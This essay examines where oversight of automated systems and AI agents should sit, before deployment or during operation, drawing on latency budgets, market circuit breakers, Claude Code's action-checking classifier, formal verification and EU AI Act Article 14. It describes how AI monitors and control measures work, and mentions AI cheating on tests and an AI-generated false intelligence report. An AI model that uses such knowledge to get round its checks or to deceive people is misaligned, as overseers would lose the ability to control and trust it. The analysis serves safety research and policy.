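# What is lost when oversight moves entirely before deployment

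## Oversight before and during operation

Oversight of an automated system means checking whether it behaves acceptably, and stopping or correcting it when it does not. Before the system is used, engineers test it, prove things about its design and limit what it can do, and a manager or a regulator approves it. While it runs, a person or a device watches it and can step in. Trading programs, power-grid equipment and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software) can do damage before a human supervisor notices, so their makers increasingly try to establish safety in advance. This may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that some assessment has to happen while an agent runs, because nobody can list every sequence of actions available to an agent built for flexible use, and thorough testing of long sequences costs more than most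 companies deploying agents can afford.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses a program to pay its suppliers. Every second, the program checks that each invoice in a batch of twenty has a valid order number and sends the payments to the bank, while an accountant follows the batches on a screen. A large supplier's file then arrives with amounts in yen labelled as dollars, and the program pays every invoice at well over a hundred times its value. The program is working as it did in testing. The accountant needs about a minute to compare a few invoices with the orders and understand the error, and in that time the program sends another sixty batches.

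### Criterion and evidence

The phrase "oversight before deployment" runs together two things that can happen at different times. Somebody has to settle the criterion for intervening, that is, the condition that calls for a halt, a block or a correction. And somebody, or some device, has to see the evidence, meaning the behaviour to which the criterion applies. For the wholesaler the possibilities look like this:

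| Arrangement | Criterion | Evidence | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and verification | before operation | before operation | trial runs on last year's invoices |
| Enforced limit or automatic monitor | before operation | during operation | software holds any batch above a certain total |
| Human judgement | during operation | during operation | the accountant reads a batch and decides |

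A fourth combination, old evidence judged by a new criterion, occurs when an inspector rereads test records after an accident elsewhere. This is a form of review and does not stop anything by itself.

Testing and live checking have more in common than the table shows. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report from a European research network, describes both as ways of checking behaviour that differ in where the behaviour comes from. A tester makes up the cases, while a runtime check takes whatever events occur. Last year's invoices happened to include no file that mixed up yen and dollars.

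Mathematical proof is also done in advance, but it covers far more possible executions than trial runs do. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, compares monitoring with model checking, which takes a mathematical model of a system and decides whether a property holds on all the model's possible executions. A monitor follows only the actual execution and at any moment has observed only its beginning, so it needs a third verdict, "cannot tell yet", besides "true" and "false". A proof applies to everything in the model, including executions that could never occur in reality, but not to anything the model leaves out.

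With an enforced limit or an automatic monitor, people set the criterion before operation and the evidence arrives during it. Suppose the finance department had ruled in January that the software must hold any batch worth more than three times the average. That ruling is an ex ante constraint, which is a limit or requirement that people fix before they put a system to use. A batch that exceeds the limit in June is live evidence. A runtime monitor is a person or mechanism that observes a system while it operates and can trigger a response. An automatic one is partly an ex ante constraint, because its designers chose beforehand what it would react to. According to Bollig, engineers also usually establish that a correct monitor is possible by analyzing a model offline before they run the monitor on the live system.

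In the hypothetical case, the yen file exceeds the limit immediately. If a small supplier had sent a single low-value invoice in a batch of large ones, the total might have stayed below the limit, and the mistake would have gone through even though the monitor was working correctly. Only the accountant can settle on a criterion on the spot. She has no rule about yen, but she knows roughly what cardboard boxes cost. A faster automatic check in her place would still use evidence from operation, but it could not set a new criterion during operation.

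### Control, oversight and supervision

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how the literature on management and on AI uses "control" and "oversight" and found that authors frequently conflate the two. They propose using "control" for measures that act before or during operation as part of running the system, such as programmed limits, formal verification and required human approval. "Oversight" would cover work done after the event, such as audits and accident reports, and work at the level of policy and management. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so through a control. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

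Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, counts as oversight because somebody still has to act on what the testers find. An anomaly detector that alerts a person is also oversight, while the intervention that follows is control. Manheim and Homewood grant that the classification depends a good deal on where one draws the edge of the system. In their example, an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine under outside oversight or as a single system of machines and people with a control inside it. When an external mechanism constrains a system's output, they prefer to treat the mechanism as an ex ante strategy for the larger system that contains both, which fits what the wholesaler's batch limit showed about automatic monitors.

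Here "oversight" covers both of their categories. Their division is useful for documenting which safeguard addresses which risk, and they offer a template for this. But it classes both a programmed payment cap and an accountant who must approve each batch as control, even though the two differ in when someone sets the criterion for allowing payments.

### The latency budget

Live evidence is worth something only while there is time to use it. The latency budget is the time between the first observable sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. An intervention has to fit inside it:

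$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{actuation}} + t_{\text{effect}} \le T_{\text{harm}}$$

Detection runs from the first sign until the monitor registers it. Decision is working out what the sign means and what to do about it. Actuation is how a monitor's finding changes what the system does, for example through a command that blocks an order or opens a switch. The last term on the left is the time the command needs to take effect, and the term on the right is the time left before irreversible harm.

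Suppose the wholesaler's bank holds each payment for 20 seconds and then passes the money on irreversibly. The accountant takes 5 seconds to notice the odd total, 60 to understand it and 3 to reach the stop button, and the bank takes 2 to withdraw the payments it still holds. That makes 70 seconds when only 20 are available. An automatic check might take 0.1 seconds to read the total, 0.4 to compare it with the limit and 0.1 to send the stop command. With the bank's 2 seconds, that makes 2.6, which leaves more than 17 to spare. The argument that people are too slow to override fast machines rests mostly on decision time, which accounts for 60 of the 70 seconds in the accountant's case.

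The accountant's stop is still useful. By the time it takes effect, about fifty batches (a thousand payments) can no longer be recalled, but the bank can return the last twenty seconds' worth and the program sends nothing more. When a failure is ongoing, an intervention that doesn't satisfy the inequality is too late to prevent the first loss but can still limit the total. A faster check does not always help. If the bank needed 25 seconds to withdraw a payment, the automatic check would be too late to save the first batch, and so would a check ten times faster. The right-hand side of the inequality can also be changed by design. If payments were held for two minutes, the accountant would have enough time.

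Process engineers, who protect chemical plants and similar sites, have long used a sum of this kind. They call the right-hand side process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the definition in the international standard IEC 61508: the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function intervenes. According to a note to the definition, the response should be quick enough even under worst-case conditions. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) adds up the response times of a sensor, the logic that reads it and the final element, such as a valve. He requires the total to be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for imprecision in the trip setting.

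A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond in less than half of the time available. Dearden thinks the figure somewhat arbitrary but calculates how much slowing it would allow. Safety functions can slow down with age as valves stick and sensors foul, and a margin of half leaves room for response time to grow by about 7 per cent a year, compounded, over ten years. A chain of sensor, logic and valve that needs 4 seconds when new would by then need about 8. Because a safety function that was fast enough when approved can become too slow some years later, Dearden wants engineers to compare the actual response time with the forecast at each periodic test.

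These definitions start the clock at different moments. IEC 61508 counts from the failure. Dearden counts from when the measurement crosses the trip setting, because it may be impossible to determine when the original failure occurred. The latency budget as defined here starts in between, at the first observable sign, so with a high threshold, part of the budget is used up before the measurement climbs far enough to trigger the monitor. A lower threshold leaves more time to respond but causes more false alarms.

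An error may produce no evidence at first. Bollig constructs a small system in which the observer can always detect a hidden error eventually, but no fixed number of steps is enough in every execution. If harm follows such an error within a fixed time, no monitor, however fast, is guaranteed to detect the error in time.

The nuclear industry does a similar subtraction for human operators. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the chance that a reactor operator fails at a task. The analyst subtracts the time required from the time available. A negative margin means inadequate time, a margin of zero means barely adequate time, and time counts as "expansive" only when the margin exceeds the time required. The analyst also splits the task into diagnosis and action, reserves enough time for the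 action and leaves the rest for diagnosis. Diagnosis includes reading the instruments, gathering information, conferring with colleagues and getting any permission the operator needs.

How long that takes varies a lot between operators, and the method uses the average. This is a looser standard than the worst-case rule for machines, because an allowance that is just long enough for the average operator will be too short for slower ones. The time scale is also very different from the wholesaler's. Under the method's definitions, an operator has "extra" time for diagnosis only when more than about half an hour is available.

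### Circuit breakers, relays and classifiers

A market circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move past a set threshold. In the United States, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a one-day fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index halts trading across the markets for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent halts trading for the rest of the day. A separate rule for single shares keeps trades within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the market during the trading day, following a formula set beforehand.

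A protective relay is a device that measures grid conditions, such as voltage and current, and triggers the disconnection of equipment when they leave set limits. According to IEEE's introduction *Power system relaying*, a relay typically responds within cycles of the disturbance, and one cycle of mains current lasts a fiftieth or a sixtieth of a second. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Protective Relaying* explains that, at medium and high voltages, the relay commands a separate switch, called a circuit breaker, to interrupt the current (the market rule is named after it). The relay detects the problem and decides when to disconnect, but the breaker has to act on that decision, so a fault in either device is enough to defeat the protection.

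An action-checking classifier is an AI model that examines actions an AI agent is about to take and allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Operations that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check, and so do edits inside the user's own project. Everything else goes to a fast yes-or-no filter, and only flagged actions go on to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. The criteria are written instructions in a fixed template from Anthropic, with slots for the destinations a user trusts, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user's explicit prohibitions apply before the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the company's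 individual and team plans would run this way unless the user had chosen otherwise.

This classifier fits the table less neatly than a relay does. Anthropic and the user write its instructions beforehand, but one instruction is to establish whether the user authorised the action, and the user may have typed the relevant sentence only a minute earlier. So part of the criterion is set during operation, and applying it takes a kind of interpretation that comparing a current with a threshold does not.

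The classifier also acts earlier than a relay, which reacts to a fault already under way and has to outpace it. The agent waits for the classifier's verdict before running an action, so the action cannot cause harm before then, and a slow check only delays the work. The same would be true if the wholesaler's accountant had to approve every batch. No wrong payment would leave before she had understood it, but the program would send one batch a minute instead of sixty. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

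## The case for settling safety in the design

The wholesaler's accountant could approve every batch, because suppliers will wait a few minutes for their money. Soldiers deciding whether to fire often can't wait that long. *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), an article by Michael Santoro for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest, and that the most important decisions come before anyone deploys the system. Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University in California, disagrees with the common view that a person should approve each shot precisely because so much depends on it. He grants that a person can serve as a backstop in traffic management, where mistakes are visible and delay does little harm.

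### Santoro's argument

Santoro argues that an operator who has to confirm or veto a strike sees the same information as the system but can process much less of it in the time available. Stress and bias affect the decision, and two operators may decide differently. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, with the help of Palantir's AI command-and-control system, Maven. One of the targets was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Maven's role is still in question, but Keating considers outdated data the likely cause. Anyone who checked the target against the same data would have found nothing wrong. Palantir later changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making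 a recommendation, which is the kind of repair Santoro favours.

His premise assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". Someone who could have telephoned a person near the school would have had more information.

Suppose intelligence reports connect a threat with a white van and give little other detail. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers who spot one have to judge from context, such as how it moves, the time of day and whether the driver behaves unusually for the area. Santoro disputes the usual view that nobody can codify such judgements and that they must stay with the people on the spot. If the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition, under stress and with an incomplete view, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

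The same reasoning applies to the accountant. She knows roughly what cardboard boxes cost, but the finance department could have given a list of usual prices to the program, which would then have held the yen file at once. This is harder in practice, because somebody has to think of the price list beforehand. For the van, somebody has to find out which cues soldiers use and provide sensors that record them, and no model yet includes a cue that a patrol learned this morning.

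Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, denies that engineers could do this for ground combat. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, describes a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from the whole situation, he argues, and more data will not give a machine that ability. But his own experience raises doubts about this view. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still leave the decision to a person, but the episode is no evidence that a person decides better.

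Whoever judges the vans will make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous events that a monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it blocks or flags. Suppose 1,010 white vans pass through a district and 10 of them carry explosives. A sensitive setting, with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, lets one dangerous van through and treats 50 harmless ones as threats. A stricter standard of proof, with rates of 40 and 1 per cent, lets four dangerous vans through and treats 10 harmless ones as threats. Changing to the stricter standard spares 40 harmless vans but lets three more bombs through, which is an improvement only if one missed bomb is less bad than about 13 attacks on harmless vans. Better sensors might lower both rates, but they cannot determine how many attacks on harmless vans are as bad as one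 missed bomb.

Santoro treats the exchange rate as a policy choice. He argues that it should reflect military doctrine, the rules of engagement and political accountability, and that it should be set in advance because operators under time pressure will not apply it consistently. This is the most convincing part of his argument, but it leaves open how often the setting needs revision. Suppose 100 dangerous vans come through in a month instead of 10, while the number of harmless vans stays at 1,000. The stricter standard still spares the same 40 harmless vans but lets 30 more bombs through, so the break-even point falls from 13 to about 1.3. The right setting can therefore change within months even if nobody's values do, and only evidence from operation would reveal the change.

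Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, distrust the final approval for a different reason. They argue that by the time a person can approve or veto a strike, algorithms may already have made decisions that shape the outcome. If so, giving the person more time at the end would help only a little.

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro extends his view to civilian services. He imagines software that sends police patrols where it predicts the most risk and turns out to send too many to minority neighbourhoods. He argues that overriding its recommendations one at a time would leave the cause in place, and that each override would have side effects in other neighbourhoods. The cause is in the training data, the measures that stand in for risk and the weight the designers gave to competing aims, so the repair has to happen there.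 He describes this as a move from oversight, which assumes that errors will occur, to guardrails, which prevent them. In his own example, however, the bias comes to light only after a series of incidents in operation.

Santoro would still have operators watch for signs that the system is failing as a whole, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what its designers expected, and step in when they find one. He calls this complementary to control through design, and objects only to relying on the override of individual decisions as the main safeguard. People are better suited to watching for drift than to vetoing single strikes, because they may have hours to think about a trend but only seconds to think about a strike. But a trend becomes visible only after some of the wrong strikes have happened. At 1,000 targets a day, about 40 more strikes will take place if an operator needs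 an hour to be sure of a pattern.

### The autonomy paradox

Operations research is the mathematical study of how to plan, schedule and allocate things under limits. A paper in that field, *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), reaches a conclusion close to Santoro's. It describes an "autonomy paradox" in which a system's design needs more formal structure and explicit constraints as the system gains autonomy. This is because autonomy brings speed and scale, which multiply the harm from small errors, and removes the person who used to look at each plan before carrying it out. The change is already happening in power grids, where operators once received recommended adjustments from an optimisation program and made them by hand. As control becomes automatic, engineers spend their effort on the reserves and operating limits that the automatic controllers must respect.

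The constraints they have in mind are of a particular kind. A semantic constraint regulates what a model produces, such as its attributes, its labels or its fairness. A structural constraint determines whether an action is feasible at all, and it has to hold at every moment of execution. In a supply-chain example that Dai and colleagues work through, a factory makes $m$ units in a given period and ships $s$. Neither number can be negative, and

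$$m \le \text{capacity}, \qquad s \le \text{opening stock} + m.$$

A factory with 300 units in stock and capacity for 200 more cannot ship 600, however sensible the plan looks. A language model told to stay within that limit may usually comply, but nothing forces it to. A separate program that rejects any shipment above 500 units enforces the limit.

*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment, but a laboratory study from late 2025 offers some support. Teams of AI agents played the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which delays lead players to order far too much. The AI teams had lower costs than human teams. According to Dai and colleagues, the gains depended less on the agents' free reasoning than on explicit objectives, rules about shared information and hard limits, such as budget caps that block panic ordering.

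Structural constraints work best when causing harm means breaking a physical or arithmetical limit. The yen payments broke no such limit, because the sums added up and every payment was feasible if the account held enough money. A balance equation also can't distinguish a van full of explosives from a van full of furniture, so the paradox supports Santoro's military case less than it first appears to. Dai and colleagues cite the engineer Mary Cummings, who would prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon until researchers can model and predict its fabrications.

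For rare conditions they propose designing against an adversary. Let $\theta$ be the decision rule, $x$ the circumstances it meets and $C(\theta, x)$ the resulting loss. Ordinary planning minimises the average loss under a distribution $P_0$ that the designer has estimated from data. The robust version is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,C(\theta, x)\,].$$

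Here $\mathcal{P}(P_0)$ is a set of plausible departures from $P_0$, such as higher demand combined with late deliveries. The adversary picks the most damaging member of the set, and the designer picks the rule that does best against that choice. The rule protects only against departures in the set. A larger set covers more surprises but produces a more cautious and expensive rule. Dai and colleagues recommend choosing the set's size from past periods of stress, so a crisis worse than any on record may fall outside the set.

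They expect this to happen. Every autonomous system, they write, meets conditions outside those for which its makers validated it. Their example is Waymo, the self-driving car company, which in December 2025 recalled vehicles whose software could let them pass stopped school buses. So the last step in their design procedure attaches triggers to the running system. If the system breaches a hard threshold, it has fewer actions available. If breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy, and if a high-risk state lasts, a person has to authorise the next commitment. In the supply-chain example, the conservative policy is a traditional stock rule that orders enough to restore a fixed level. Designers choose the thresholds, the fallback and the person responsible before deployment, but these safeguards all depend on measurements taken during operation.

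### Proofs and their assumptions

The most demanding version of the design-first view would replace testing with mathematical proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues call it guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A specification might limit the risk the system adds compared with doing nothing:

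$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{harm} \mid \text{system does nothing}) + \varepsilon.$$

The subscript $M$ means that both probabilities come from the world model, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra risk that people have decided to accept.

A certificate of this kind can be much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that decreases along every path a system can take towards its resting state. Once someone has found one, a checker only has to confirm that it always decreases, without simulating every path. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann wants AI to do the difficult search and a small, trusted program to do the checking. A proof also has to cover every case in the model. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview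 with the government research agency that funds the programme, Dalrymple says he therefore expects a proof to be harder for an AI system to cheat on than a set of tests.

The guarantee depends on everything that goes into it. Suppose the wholesaler had a proof that its program never pays more than the amount on a valid invoice. The program would still have met this specification when it paid out the yen file, because it paid exactly the amounts on the invoices. Preventing the loss would have required a world model that included mislabelled currencies or a specification that referred to what the wholesaler actually owed. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people must then audit with care. She also notes that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies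 to the system actually in use.

The programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", frameworks that verify safety first. By late 2025 general AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. The programme put the £18 million it had set aside for training specialised models into verification tools instead. Ammann, who was director by May 2026, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme had already shown that engineers could build formally verified components.

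Software suits this approach well because a program's behaviour is comparatively easy to describe exactly. For a neural network that controls a power grid, Ammann thinks an explicit proof of stability may be infeasible, and she hopes AI can learn to construct certificates instead. Her plan also includes monitoring during operation. Software would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report anomalies that might affect safety, to alert people when the proof's assumptions no longer held.

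None of these authors would move oversight entirely before deployment. Doing so would be correct in the limiting case where the world model left out nothing that mattered and the specification covered every harm, because a monitor would then have nothing to find. Outside that case, the dispute is about how much to rely on earlier decisions when something unforeseen happens.

### Situations nobody foresaw

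Santoro argues that settled rules matter most in new and ambiguous situations, because intuition is weakest then. Critics of automated targeting often object that combat is too varied for any set of training data. He replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive operational data, a single person with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle it better.

This is plausible as a claim about finding the right action, but an operator can do something useful without finding it. In The Gilmer Mirror's *The human override that military AI needs before it fails* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky describes an analyst with seconds to decide whether to trust an alert about a vehicle. He puts the most weight on whether the analyst can ask for more evidence, challenge the alert and stop a dangerous sequence of actions. Santoro's argument also depends on the operator having no more information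 than the system, which is no longer true once the operator asks for evidence and gets an answer from outside the system.

Stopping requires a safe state, meaning a condition such as halted or disconnected in which the system does no further harm. Let $q$ be the probability, as the operator sees it, that something is badly wrong, $H$ the harm that would follow if the system carried on in that case, and $D$ the cost of stopping. If a stop would work in time, it is worthwhile when

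$$qH > D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{D}{H}.$$

Suppose an hour's pause costs the wholesaler $500 in late fees and the yen file would cost it $1 million. The accountant should stop the program if she thinks there is more than one chance in 2,000 that something is wrong. Noticing that the totals look odd is enough, even if she doesn't know about the yen. If a pause cost $900,000, she would have to be more than 90 per cent sure, which would require understanding what had happened. Santoro's argument is therefore weak when a pause costs little, and becomes stronger as the cost of a pause approaches the cost of the error.

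A supporter of the design-first view could answer that engineers should build the system to halt by itself when conditions look unfamiliar. The triggers that Dai and colleagues propose do this, and so would Ammann's comparison of observations with the model, but both respond only to quantities that somebody chose to measure. A person offers some protection against the remaining surprises if she has other sources of information, and hardly any if she is looking at the same screen. Neither an automatic stop nor a person helps when an error looks familiar, as in 2009, when Ramos saw nothing strange because every report agreed.

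A military case shows how useful it can be to hold back. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computerised warning system reported an American missile launch in 1983. Petrov believed the alarm was false and did not pass the warning on. He was right, and he did not need to know what had caused the false alarm. But one success is little evidence of how often officers would judge correctly, and his silence could have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

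*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the other case, a recent one. A report circulated in the spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was entirely false. According to Keating's summary of the story, the military was preparing to board the ship and had planes in the air before anyone discovered the error. A boarding can usually wait, so calling it off did far less harm than a clash between nuclear powers would have. But the analyst who let the false report through was also a person. It is not publicly known how the error came to light.

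In other cases, stopping does harm. If the white van is driving at a checkpoint and does carry explosives, holding fire may get the soldiers there killed. In an emergency department, as Dai and colleagues point out, a small rise in arrivals can push the queue past the point where it grows rapidly, so switching off the triage software at a busy hour would delay patients who need immediate treatment. Power grids have load shedding, which disconnects a few users to keep the grid stable for most. In cases like these, the operator needs an acceptable fallback, such as a simpler triage rule that nurses already know. Engineers and managers have to prepare it beforehand, because an operator with only a few seconds may have time to switch to a fallback but not to devise one.

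## The case for a person who can step in

A prepared fallback helps only if a person or device detects in time that the usual procedure is failing. Santoro doubts that a person under pressure will do this better than a well-designed system. But a supervisor does more than make that judgment. She may notice a problem that no rule names, and she may have the authority to change the goal or waive a rule. Waiting for her gives others time to object, and she has to answer for the outcome afterwards. A machine could take over one of these functions without performing the others.

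### Four functions of a supervisor

Detection is the most familiar of these, as when the accountant notices the yen error. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe a graver case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. In 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews went on alert. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another. A program could have made the same comparison if somebody had specified it beforehand, but it is harder to specify what other evidence would settle the matter once an alarm looks wrong.

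Even with perfect detection, somebody needs the authority to step in. Suppose the wholesaler's software enforces its batch limit in November, when the company stocks up for Christmas. The large batches are genuine, and suppliers will go unpaid until somebody waives the limit. Or suppose a product turns out to be dangerous after the wholesaler has ordered it. The invoice is still valid, but the company no longer wants the software to pay every valid invoice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people who control it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed this condition for autonomous weapons in 2018. When those people's reasons change after deployment, somebody needs the power to change the system's instructions.

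Delay can help even if the supervisor notices nothing. While an invoice waits on the accountant's desk, the supplier may ring to correct it, or a colleague in purchasing may ask why cardboard has become so expensive. If the US military had boarded the Chinese ship within seconds of receiving the false report, it could not have called the operation off. A delay set by a timer can also help, as long as the people who might object hear about the action before it happens.

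A person who is answerable for a decision has to explain it and face the consequences. This gives her a reason to take care beforehand and gives anyone she harms somewhere to take a complaint. A protective relay can log exactly why it tripped, but nobody can discipline it or claim damages from it.

A defender of human intervention can therefore grant that people are slow and often wrong, but still argue that a running system needs somebody with separate information, the power to stop or redirect it, and a personal stake in using that power well. This argument is most convincing when a pause causes little disruption, the harm is irreversible, and the reasons to object are likely to come from outside the system.

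### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a version of this demand for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

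The article requires a person to approve every decision in only one field, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 provides for an overseer to detect problems and to override or stop the system. It does not require providers to let the overseer change the system's goal, and only the biometric rule builds in a delay. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

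These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that on 29 June 2026 the Council approved a regulation postponing them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules*, the stand-alone uses include critical infrastructure, education and employment, and the regulated products include lifts and toys.

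The wholesaler's program would probably fall outside Article 14. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat agents that check invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. Weapons are also outside the article, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. For agents that the article covers, Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance by early 2026 and that the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems intended to work largely without people.

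### Rules written in advance

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern outcomes once systems act faster than anyone can oversee them. Legislatures, courts and auditors assume there will be time to observe behaviour, find a violation and correct it. An agent that makes thousands of decisions in milliseconds leaves no time for this. Rohde imagines a chief executive who sets a strategy and an AI system that carries it out through countless small choices nobody reviews. She keeps her formal authority, but in practice the system decides how the company pursues its goals.

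He gives two further reasons why better rules would not be enough. People never state their goals completely, so a system told to cut costs will sacrifice any quality that nobody measures. And complex systems tend to fail through drift, in which each decision is defensible but the decisions add up to a result nobody intended.

The argument from speed proves less than Rohde claims, because a rule can constrain a decision without predicting it. The wholesaler's batch limit works at the payment program's own speed and stops the yen file, though its authors never thought of yen. Rohde also appeals to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety he takes to mean that a regulator must match the complexity and speed of what it regulates. Ashby's law is about variety and not speed. If a system can suffer $V_D$ kinds of disturbance and its regulator has $V_R$ responses, the number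 of different outcomes $V_O$ satisfies

$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R},$$

provided that the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. A halt does not meet this condition. It turns a great many different errors into the same outcome, a stopped program, so a very simple regulator can sometimes be enough.

Incomplete goals and drift are harder to answer, because they concern what a rule's writers left out. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that would run beside an AI system, compare its behaviour with expected norms, detect drift and let people intervene before the outcome. The paper is conceptual and reports no test. People would have to write the norms in advance and read the twin's warnings in time to intervene. Rohde makes a good case for oversight during operation, but he does not show that people can provide it at machine speed.

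To prevent the problem from arising, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent, which they define as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. On their five-level scale, a model at the lowest level has no influence on what a program does next. At the middle levels, models choose between paths, call tools and decide when to continue. Developers still determine which functions exist at all of these levels, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. At the top level, the agent can create functions its developers never considered, but the guardrails cover only what people foresaw.

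One review examined product claims and earlier research in terms of fourteen values, including accuracy and truthfulness. It found that risks to safety, privacy and security rose with autonomy, and it found no clear benefit from full autonomy. It recommends semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides, so that a person can still stop them.

This review was qualitative, so it does not measure how quickly the risks rise. Whether an agent counts as fully autonomous also depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, which would put it at the top of the scale, but it is constrained by blocked actions and permission checks. If those constraints hold, it is not fully autonomous by the definition, whether or not a person is watching. Gardhouse and colleagues note that by 2026 people were widely using agents to produce software, so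 it is harder to argue that agents that run their own code bring no clear benefit.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known objection to relying on a human backstop comes from "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Lisanne Bainbridge argued there that automation leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Both skills fade without practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide it. The operator also needs more skill than before, because she is called on only when something unusual happens, and she needs time to understand the current state of the process.

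People are also poor at watching. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary of her paper, applies this to drivers who are supposed to take over from a self-driving car in an emergency. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

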